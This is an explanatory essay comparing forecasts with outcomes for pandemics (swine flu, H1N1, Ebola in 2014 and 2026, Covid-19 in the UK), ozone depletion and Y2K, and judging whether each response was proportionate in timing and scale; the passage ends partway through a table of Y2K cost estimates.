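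Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 swine flu response, chaired WHO's outside review committee. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing and accepted the decision to declare a pandemic, but it agreed with critics that WHO should have disclosed its advisers' interests, had made its pandemic phases needlessly complex, and had described pandemics inconsistently. Until May 2009, a page on WHO's website had mentioned enormous numbers of deaths, which made the later definition look like a convenient change. The committee also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, a finding largely forgotten in the argument over whether this one had been hype.

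Flynn was right that the pandemic was less severe than planners had imagined, but the death count he used was too low. In 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Two years later, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the pandemic had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. That is within the usual range for seasonal flu, but about four-fifths of the dead were under 65, so each death meant many more years of life lost than a typical seasonal flu death.

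### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The early error with Ebola was underreaction. Previous outbreaks had been far smaller, and most experts expected this one to stay small too. Guinea notified WHO on 23 March 2014 of an outbreak that had probably begun the previous December. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, four and a half months after the notification.

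Forecasts of the West African Ebola epidemic then became too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity to the cessation* (Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen, 2019) cites one that projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone alone by 20 January 2015, and another that gave a worst case of 170,000 for a single Liberian county. Even a model that assumed each patient would infect fewer people over time suggested more than 140,000 cases. The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths. Such overestimates were typical. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 22 forecasts that assumed no additional control measures, and 18 of them were too high.

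Most of the models started from the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Early estimates for Ebola were about 1.5 to 2.5. If that number stays constant and nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases double at regular intervals. Starting from 4,000 cases at the end of August, close to the total that the three countries had reported, a doubling time of 20 days would produce seven doublings and 512,000 cases by 20 January, about 140 days later. If each doubling instead took ten days longer than the one before, the curve would be identical for the first 20 days, but the same 140 days would contain only four doublings (20, 30, 40 and 50 days) and the total would be 64,000.

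Growth slowed even where nobody from abroad had intervened. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) found in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that cases in individual districts grew rapidly for only a few rounds of transmission before growth flattened. Ebola spreads by close contact, and more than 70 per cent of infections passed within families or extended families, so the virus soon ran out of new people to infect around each patient. This was not visible in national totals, because outbreaks were starting in new districts as they faded in old ones. WHO published the district data only in November, after the main surge. In Chretien's review, forecasts that allowed for slowing growth had about 90 per cent less error than the others.

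The response to the Ebola epidemic may explain part of the gap between projected and actual cases. The CDC projected 550,000 cases, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones, but also projected that the epidemic would be nearly over by the same date if 70 per cent of patients were in effective isolation. Adam Kucharski and colleagues later estimated that extra treatment beds prevented about 57,000 cases in Sierra Leone. Adding these to the actual total gives roughly 85,000, still far below 550,000.

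In Liberia, too, it is hard to give foreign aid most of the credit for Ebola's decline. Uekermann and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number there was below 1 by the third week of September, the week President Obama announced that American troops would build treatment centres. Most of those centres opened after the decline and saw few patients or none. Uekermann and colleagues also tested whether the epidemic slowed because a small group at very high risk, such as health workers, caught the disease early. This explanation fit the data only if the group's risk was more than 1,000 times everyone else's, but the actual figure for health workers was about 100 times. They concluded that people had mostly learned caution once Ebola reached their own community.

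The main error in the Ebola forecasts was leaving out how ordinary people reacted and how the disease spreads through families. Chowell and colleagues think the alarming numbers probably prompted the strong international response, so a forecast that is too high can help correct an underreaction.

### What forecasters expected from Covid-19

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the state of the pandemic at the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians recruited through social media, and they included 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. Their median answers appear below beside the outcomes.

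| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts expected less than half of the deaths that occurred, but their estimate of the worldwide death rate among infected people was more than twice the later estimate. The public made more extreme versions of both errors, believing that the virus was several times deadlier than it was and that hardly anybody would catch it. They would therefore have seemed panicked in a poll that asked only about the danger to an infected person, and complacent in one that asked about total deaths.

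The experts underestimated deaths mostly because they expected too few infections. Multiplying their median forecast for infections by their median forecast for the British death rate gives 38,000 deaths, half the recorded number. This breakdown is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. The infection and death rate outcomes are also model estimates. The count of deaths is firmer, though it includes only people who died within 28 days of a positive test.

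Some of the experts may have expected the government to prevent a second wave, in which case part of their error was about politics. But the first wave alone proved their median forecast wrong, since one later estimate is that about 48,600 people had died in England by 1 July.

Experts and the public were also overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked each person for a range that had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained the actual number of UK deaths only 36 per cent of the time, and the public's 10 per cent. Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic were also overconfident, but they were too high. Overly narrow ranges seem to be the more consistent error, while whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on the disease.

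In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 weekly surveys of 41 specialists in modelling infectious disease in the United States from February to May 2020, and averaged the answers into a single forecast. Its central estimate for American deaths in 2020 ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, while the count used in the paper reached 336,802. In the first four surveys, the forecast of cases by the end of the week was on average 51 per cent too low. After the researchers began sending participants their results each week, the average error fell to about 2.5 per cent.

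The combined forecast's range was wide enough to include the outcome every time, unlike the British experts' individual ranges. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, it gave about a 45 per cent chance of more than 250,000 deaths. A central estimate that is too low does less harm when it comes with such a warning, because a 45 per cent chance of a quarter of a million deaths is far above any sensible threshold for action. A model that the federal government was using later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

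People outside the field were further off. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Cheese and Coulton, 2021) surveyed 823 UK residents between 18 and 20 March 2020, just before lockdown. About 61 per cent expected fewer than 10,000 British deaths. Doctors and nurses guessed only slightly higher than the rest. The survey spread through WhatsApp and email, and most respondents were under 40, so the sample doesn't represent the country. Still, two days before the survey began, official advisers at Imperial College London had publicly warned of about 250,000 deaths even with measures to soften the epidemic.

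### The lost month

The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Heather Hallett, published its findings on government decisions in November 2025. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett summed up the response of the four UK governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. By then, scientific advisers knew that the virus had left China and was causing much more serious illness there than officials had reported. Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case 80 per cent of the population would catch it, and that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope. Given this evidence, the governments should have sped up their response, but they didn't.

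On 16 March the government advised people to avoid contact with others, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown. Hallett found that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a 2021 paper from Imperial College, estimated how England's death toll would have changed if the first lockdown had started a week earlier or later. The researchers modelled how the virus spread between age groups and through hospitals and care homes, and fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions and test results in seven English regions. This let them estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each point in the spring. When they moved the lockdown's effect a week earlier, modelled deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400,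 so an earlier lockdown could have prevented between roughly 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Moving it a week later raised modelled deaths to 132,800.

A week matters so much because infections can grow exponentially, an assumption that misled the Ebola forecasters but fits a respiratory virus better. If infections double every three and a half days, stopping growth a week earlier leaves a quarter as many. A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found almost the same reduction when it modelled both voluntary distancing and lockdown starting a week earlier, with 74 per cent fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It also estimated that full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

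The 23,000 figure covers only the first wave. The Imperial paper itself warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came earlier. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* pointed out that the Inquiry did not say the pandemic's total UK toll of 227,000 deaths would have been lower. Some people whom an earlier lockdown would have saved in April might have died in January, but others would have lived until they could be vaccinated. Delaying infections therefore had value, although nobody could be sure of that in March 2020.

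### The case against the finding

The most serious technical objection predates the Inquiry's report by four years. The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the Imperial model for *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021). The original allowed the trend in transmission to change only at 12 dates, which the modellers had picked to match government announcements and measures. If people had begun staying at home on their own between two of those dates, the model could show the change as an effect of the lockdown. When Wood and Wit instead estimated from the data when transmission changed, they found that infections were probably already falling some days before 23 March. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for saying how many people would have died under a different lockdown date.

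If they are right, the figure of 23,000 is unreliable, and so is the claim that only a compulsory lockdown could have stopped the first wave. But the response would still have been too late, because if advice and voluntary distancing were already working by 23 March, giving the same advice a week or two sooner would also have saved many lives. Hallett makes a similar point when she says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or, conceivably, unnecessary.

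Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser at the time, attacked the Inquiry for a different reason. He accused it of rewriting history, because the experts had "advised us to do almost nothing" and expected natural immunity by September. The Inquiry itself found that government scientists had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised against early restrictions, so the mainstream view was part of the error. That helps ministers' defence for early March, but much less for February, when they could have expanded testing and planned restrictions before there was agreement on immunity.

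Other critics think the larger mistake was doing too much. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who advised the Scottish government, argued in *The Year the World Went Mad* (2022) that Britain acted too late and then too drastically, when earlier and lighter measures could have been enough. The Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter by three epidemiologists and public health researchers in October 2020, went further, calling for protection of the old and the sick while everyone else returned to normal life. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects the criticism that the March 2020 lockdown was wrong, because by then the spread of the virus would otherwise have led to an unacceptable loss of life. But Hallett accepts that lockdowns did lasting harm to children, mental health and the treatment of other diseases, and says that no government examined those harms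 closely enough beforehand.

Sweden is a partial test, because it never imposed a general lockdown and kept schools open for younger children. In 2020 it had many more deaths per head than Norway, Finland or Denmark, but over the first three years its excess deaths were among the lowest in Europe. Swedes changed their behaviour a great deal without orders and many of them live alone, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened in London without a lockdown. Sweden's own commission of inquiry provides stronger evidence. It concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on advice had been right, but that the early measures had been too few and too late. It therefore agreed with Britain's inquiry about the first weeks, although the two countries had opposite policies.

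They would probably disagree about what came after. Hallett says the British government repeated its mistake in the autumn, when a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began on 5 November. Scotland used strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. By then ministers had good data and a forecast of a second wave, so they could no longer plead ignorance. From November, successful vaccine trials also made each month of delaying infections more valuable. That makes strict measures in the winter of 2020–21 easier to justify than critics allow. Long school closures are harder to defend because children rarely became seriously ill. Whether those closures were an overreaction depends on how much they slowed the virus and on the weight given to lost schooling, and the Inquiry is handling much of that evidence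 separately.

### Ebola again, 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola. The next day the official count in Congo was 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths. The true number was probably higher, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026).

For the outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, modellers published scenarios that depended on the response. In CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), only about one simulation in 20 passed 10,000 cases within three months if 70 per cent of patients entered isolation. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread*, a review by the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, gave a 65 per cent chance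 of more than 20,000 cases if only 20 per cent of patients entered isolation and nobody took other measures. ECDC considered all such estimates highly uncertain because the data were poor.

Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak world's second-largest, deadliest in country's history* (2026) reported that Congo had confirmed 4,945 cases and 2,325 deaths by 16 August, near the end of the three months. That is well below the bleak scenario, though confirmed cases exclude people who were never tested. WHO's director-general warned that month that, at its current pace, the epidemic would pass the West African one. It has kept growing since. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 7,890 confirmed cases on 23 September, and Euronews' *Ebola outbreak in Congo reaches 12,000 cases* (2026) put the total above 12,000 on 26 November. If these counts cover the same kind of case, the doubling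 time lengthened from about 56 days to about 106, and new cases per day fell slightly, from about 78 to about 64. Four days later the death toll had passed 6,000, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026).

Slower growth doesn't make the response adequate. In mid-August the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, said the response needed three times the treatment capacity and twice the number of burial teams. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July when WHO's advisers met in late August and praised its rapid control (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). But Uganda had a much easier problem, so the contrast isn't just between a fast response and a slow one. Its first two confirmed patients were travellers in the capital, whereas Congo's responders have had to work amid violence. In its latest recommendations, on 27 November,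 WHO (2026) called for better security and faster research.

Ebola specialists make errors of this kind too. During the last months of an earlier Congolese epidemic, in 2019–20, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, asked 15 specialists each month how many cases to expect in particular health districts. In the same surveys, the specialists overestimated how many districts would have two or more cases and underestimated how many would have 20 or more. For January 2020 they gave no chance of 20 cases in the town of Beni, which had 22. The epidemic was fading, so the evidence that they underestimated large flare-ups rests on few examples.

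The other international alert of 2026, for hantavirus, ended quickly. WHO's chief declared the outbreak of the virus, which people usually catch from rodents, over on 2 July, according to allAfrica's *Taking the World's Temperature* (2026).

### Scores

Covid-19 has two rows in the table below because the character of the British response changed after the first wave. The row for 2026 is provisional. For Ebola in 2014, the scale column lists the late American building programme in Liberia as excessive because transmission there had already fallen, although commanders could not have been sure of that when they began.

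| Outbreak | Forecast of harm | Timing of response | Scale of response | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Too high | Vaccine production timely; no later review | Too large from October | CDC leaders and the White House |
| H1N1, 2009 | Spread about right; severity too high | Orders prompt; delivery late, above all to poor countries | Too large in some rich countries | Planners, and officials who wrote the contracts |
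| Ebola, 2014 | Too low until summer; too high from September | Months late | Too small, then too large in Liberia | WHO and governments first, modellers later |
| Covid-19 in the UK, first wave | Deaths too low; worldwide death rate too high | Weeks late | Too small until mid-March | Ministers, scientific advisers and the public |
| Covid-19 in the UK, from autumn 2020 | Second wave foreseen | Late in England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Disputed, especially for schools | Ministers |
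| Ebola, 2026 | Too early to score | Late in Congo, prompt in Uganda | Too small in Congo so far | Governments and donors, with violence a large obstacle |

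## Ozone depletion

Ozone depletion is much slower than an epidemic, and it has happened only once, so nobody was correcting for an earlier mistake. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. The threat came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers had used since the 1930s in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids because they are cheap, don't burn and react with almost nothing.

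That stability lets CFCs drift up into the stratosphere intact. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each one takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, and when the result meets a loose oxygen atom, the chlorine goes free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

### Forecasts that rose and then fell

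Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this mechanism in *Nature* in 1974. According to *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, they predicted that ozone would fall by 7 to 13 per cent over the next century. Nobody had yet measured any loss. The warning rested on laboratory chemistry and the buildup of CFCs in the air.

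The US National Academy of Sciences then estimated the eventual loss of ozone four times in eight years. It predicted a loss of 7.5 per cent in 1976 and 16.5 per cent in 1979, with half of the latter expected within 30 years, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). According to a British government report of the same period, scientists understood too little for such numbers to mean much. The Academy cut its estimate to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*. By then, according to Reason, the Academy thought total ozone might even increase.

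The central estimate of ozone loss fell by a factor of about five between 1979 and 1984, so a minister could reasonably have concluded that the danger was fading. The basic theory stayed the same during this period. The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates, and the predicted loss depends heavily on how quickly chlorine gets locked into harmless compounds.

Even the lowest estimate implied considerable harm, though. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Academy's 1982 report estimated that each 1 per cent of lost ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer. A loss of 2 to 4 per cent would therefore cause 24,000 to 120,000 additional cases. The estimates also assumed constant emissions, but by the mid-1980s emissions were growing.

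### The hole

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but its software flagged them as suspect, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. Models had predicted that ozone would fall by a few per cent over a century, with the greatest loss at a height of about 40 kilometres. They had not predicted a collapse over one continent within a few weeks each spring, at less than half that height.

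The modellers had left out chemical reactions on surfaces. Most stratospheric chlorine is tied up in two inactive compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which barely react with each other as gases. But in the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong wind called the polar vortex isolates the air, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. The two compounds react quickly on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. The nitrogen that would normally bind the chlorine again stays frozen in the particles as nitric acid. When the sun returns, sunlight splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which begin to destroy ozone.

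The models also lacked the reactions that keep the destruction going. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so the second reaction above hardly occurs. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, sunlight breaks up the pair, and both chlorine atoms are freed to destroy more ozone.

Scientists knew that polar clouds existed but had not thought their surfaces mattered much. That would be hard to call negligent. Their mistake was closer to that of the pandemic forecasters, whose ranges were too narrow. The Academy's range of 2 to 4 per cent was also far too narrow, because it could not include the effects of reactions that nobody had put in the model.

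### What governments decided before they knew the cause

| Year | Estimated eventual loss, or finding | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 7–13 per cent | None |
| 1976 | 7.5 per cent | Academy advises waiting up to two years before regulating |
| 1978–80 | 16.5 per cent | United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restrict CFCs in spray cans; European Community agrees to a 30 per cent cut in that use |
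| 1982 | 5–9 per cent | No new controls of any size |
| 1984 | 2–4 per cent | Treaty talks continue |
| 1985 | Antarctic hole reported in May | Vienna Convention, signed in March |
| 1987 | Aircraft measurements inside the hole | Montreal Protocol, adopted in September |
| 1990–92 | Cause of the hole established | Rich countries agree to end CFC production by 2000, then by 1996 |

The bans on CFCs in spray cans, which made up more than half of American CFC use, cost little because other propellants were available and many shoppers had already switched to pumps and roll-ons. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and solvents, and producers resisted limits on those uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting the ozone layer, but the industry argued for years that a model was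 not evidence. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses, and the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. The Option Space, an online newsletter, describes this as ten years of successful lobbying against regulation, which fits refrigerators and foams but not spray cans.

The Vienna Convention committed its members to cooperate on research but required no cuts. Countries adopted it about two months before Farman's paper appeared, so the ozone hole can't have prompted it. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze CFC consumption and then halve it from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, with a ten-year delay for developing countries. It also required governments to review the controls against the latest science at least every four years.

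While diplomats were finishing that text, NASA aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the hole to find out what caused it. Some scientists still favoured air movements or the solar cycle over chlorine as the explanation. The flights found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply exactly where ozone fell, which convinced most of them that chlorine was responsible. The researchers announced their first results only after the Protocol was adopted. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was unknown.

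The Option Space treats the hole as the shock that made the treaty possible, and ministers who had seen the pictures probably did not ignore them. But the content of the treaty supports Benedick. Halving CFCs made sense as a response to gradual global ozone loss, whereas closing the hole would have required ending production. Governments agreed to end production in London in 1990, once they knew what caused the hole, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they agreed to do so sooner. They adopted the spray-can bans, the Vienna Convention and the first halving before they had an explanation for the hole.

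Industry changed its position at about the same time. In March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern mid-latitudes as well, and within days DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. By early 1989, fifteen producers were sponsoring a study of the safety of substitutes, with more than 50 scientists involved, according to the first assessment under the Protocol, published on the website of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency.

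### The world without the treaty

The prevention paradox is especially strong here, because we can't observe an Earth that kept using CFCs. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated one in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. Their computer model links chemistry, sunlight and winds, so that losing ozone cools the stratosphere, and the cooling in turn changes the winds and the chemistry. They let CFCs and related gases grow by 3 per cent a year, about half the rate of the early 1970s, ran the model to 2065, and compared the result with a run in which countries followed the treaty.

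Without controls, the simulated world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes lasted all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere persisted until the early 2050s, then almost vanished within about five years because the air there became cold enough for the kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Skin-burning ultraviolet light more than doubled in mid-latitude summers.

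The actual loss was about 2 per cent outside the polar regions between 2017 and 2020, relative to the 1964–1980 average, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. The two baselines differ slightly, but that hardly matters given the 15-point gap.

*It's official*, a post on the geoscience blog All-geo, points out that the simulation omits the effect of the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, on sea temperatures, as well as the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere. A bigger weakness is the assumption that people would have kept making CFCs while ozone fell by half. They would almost certainly have changed course, so the 2065 figure overstates what the 1987 treaty achieved compared with the most likely alternative, a later treaty.

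A shorter simulation avoids most of that problem because it assumes fewer decades of inaction. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Nature Communications*, estimated conditions in 2013, 26 years after the treaty, had there been no Protocol. The Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger, the cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there as well, and the loss over northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15 per cent. In a later simulation, Paul Young and colleagues (2021) included the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants. They found that without the Protocol, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, adding 0.5 to 1 °C of warming.

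Simulations of a world without controls deserve more trust than the usual claim that a disaster was averted, because researchers had tested the mechanism of ozone depletion in the laboratory and inside the ozone hole. The damage was also already measurable when the strict controls began.

### Where recovery stands

The treaty's Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Concentrations of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third, relative to levels before the hole, since peaking around 2000, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. WMO and UNEP publish the official scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045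 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept to their policies. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at its peak, the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and notes that ozone inside the hole stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

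Some of the remaining trouble comes from an optimistic forecast in the treaty. Its drafters exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, assuming that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the leak at about 3.6 per cent and found that production is rising. They estimate that, if nothing changes, this will delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by about seven years. Cheating has been a smaller problem so far. In 2018 scientists found unexpected emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of them to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that continued emissions about five times as large as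 these would have delayed Antarctic recovery by well over a decade.

### Lucky or proportionate

People cite ozone as proof both that societies wait too long and that they can act in time. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* calls the response "concerted and speedy". But the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the warning, when the hole was already open. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued in his 1995 Nobel lecture that humanity had been lucky. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and he said that if industry had happened to build its products on bromine, a hole could have appeared everywhere and in every season in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Protocol to work as well as it did.

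In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports EPA estimates from the late 1980s that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths over several generations. Those figures put the action threshold at about 0.6 per cent. Even if the benefits were a tenth as large, the threshold would be only about 6 per cent, and the mainstream view in 1987 was that ozone loss was far more likely than that. Acting before anyone had explained the hole was therefore well justified.

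The early 1980s are harder to judge. Without substitutes, a ban on CFC refrigerants would have cost far more than it did a decade later, and forecasts of ozone loss were falling. But governments could have kept up enough pressure, at little cost, for companies to go on looking for substitutes. DuPont stopped its research on them around 1980, when regulation no longer seemed likely. Governments can fairly be faulted for letting the pressure drop, given the evidence they had then.

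So the policy was mostly proportionate, apart from a lapse of five or six years in the middle. Negotiators responding to a forecast of modest global ozone loss had set up a treaty they could tighten. The chemistry caused a much worse problem, and by luck such a treaty was what it required.

| Stage | Forecast of harm | Timing of response | Scale of response | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans, 1974–80 | Uncertain, and rising | Prompt in North America and Scandinavia, slower elsewhere | About right where countries banned them | European governments and producers |
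| Other uses, 1980–86 | Too low; no warning of the hole | Several years late | Too small | Modellers, the US government and producers |
| Treaty controls, 1987–92 | Too low until 1988 | Ahead of proof of the hole's cause | Defensible in 1987, about right by 1992 | Few, on the evidence of the time |
| Exempt industrial uses, to 2026 | Leaks too low | Late | Too small, with modest harm so far | Treaty members and their advisers |

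## Y2K

Y2K was the fear that computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Simulations give a fair idea of what CFCs would have done to the ozone layer without a treaty, but nobody has produced a comparable estimate for Y2K without the repairs. Comparing the well prepared with the countries, schools and small firms that did much less settles part of the disagreement.

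### How the fault worked and spread

Early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1967 became 67. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led international Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, thinks this was sensible in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and data was often kept on 80-column punched cards. He explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the habit persisted partly for compatibility but mainly because programmers didn't expect their programs to last until 2000.

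A program that stores years as two digits can treat 2000 as 1900. If it calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, a child born in 1995 is 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999 but 0 − 95 = −95 in 2000, or 95 if the program drops the minus sign. An error of this kind in payroll software at Berlin's German Opera stopped child subsidies for some employees. The same fault could make a valid credit card look expired or put the newest records at the wrong end of a file. Some programs also did not treat 2000 as a leap year, and the clocks in some personal computers went back to 1980.

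A faulty system could stop, or keep running and send wrong dates to systems that had no fault. Two repaired systems could also read the same date differently. The cheapest repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as a year in the 1900s. If a supplier's system used 19 as the cutoff and its customer's used 49, the supplier's would read 25 as 1925 and the customer's would read it as 2025.

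Many unrelated systems also shared the fault and might fail on the same night. A leap-year error had already shown how this could happen. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, control software at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the shutdown in time to switch to manual control. Engineers worried most about embedded systems, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machinery. About 7 billion existed in 1996, and nobody knew which ones relied on a date.

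### What officials expected

Senior managers were slow to notice the Y2K problem. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of it, but only 15 per cent of senior managers were. Only 8 per cent of the organisations had done a full audit. The New York Stock Exchange, by contrast, had finished its Y2K work by late 1996, after seven years and $30 million.

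In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, chair of the US Senate's special committee on the problem, said he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). The committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, came out early the next year and criticised the lack of a national plan to keep critical infrastructure working. It dismissed talk of the death of civilisation but called for more work to avert serious disruptions, according to Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999).

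By the autumn of 1999 the mainstream view was much calmer. In November the US Commerce Department published Brown and Campbell's (1999) *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, which forecast at most a "transient" effect on American growth. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), sponsored by the UN and funded by the World Bank, had been predicting since September that there would be few if any serious disruptions. Some private analysts were still alarmed. One, Nick Gogerty, forecast $1.1 trillion in damage worldwide and called official optimism "potentially reckless", according to Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages cost US$1.1 trillion*.

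American officials were still worried about other countries, and in November the State Department issued a travel advisory for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* (2000), a press report. The Australian Treasury was less alarmed. It thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence, and was puzzled that anybody rated Germany and Japan as high risk, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

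### What it cost and what failed

Most of the main cost estimates appear in the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | About $100 billion | – |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | $150–225 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
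| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |
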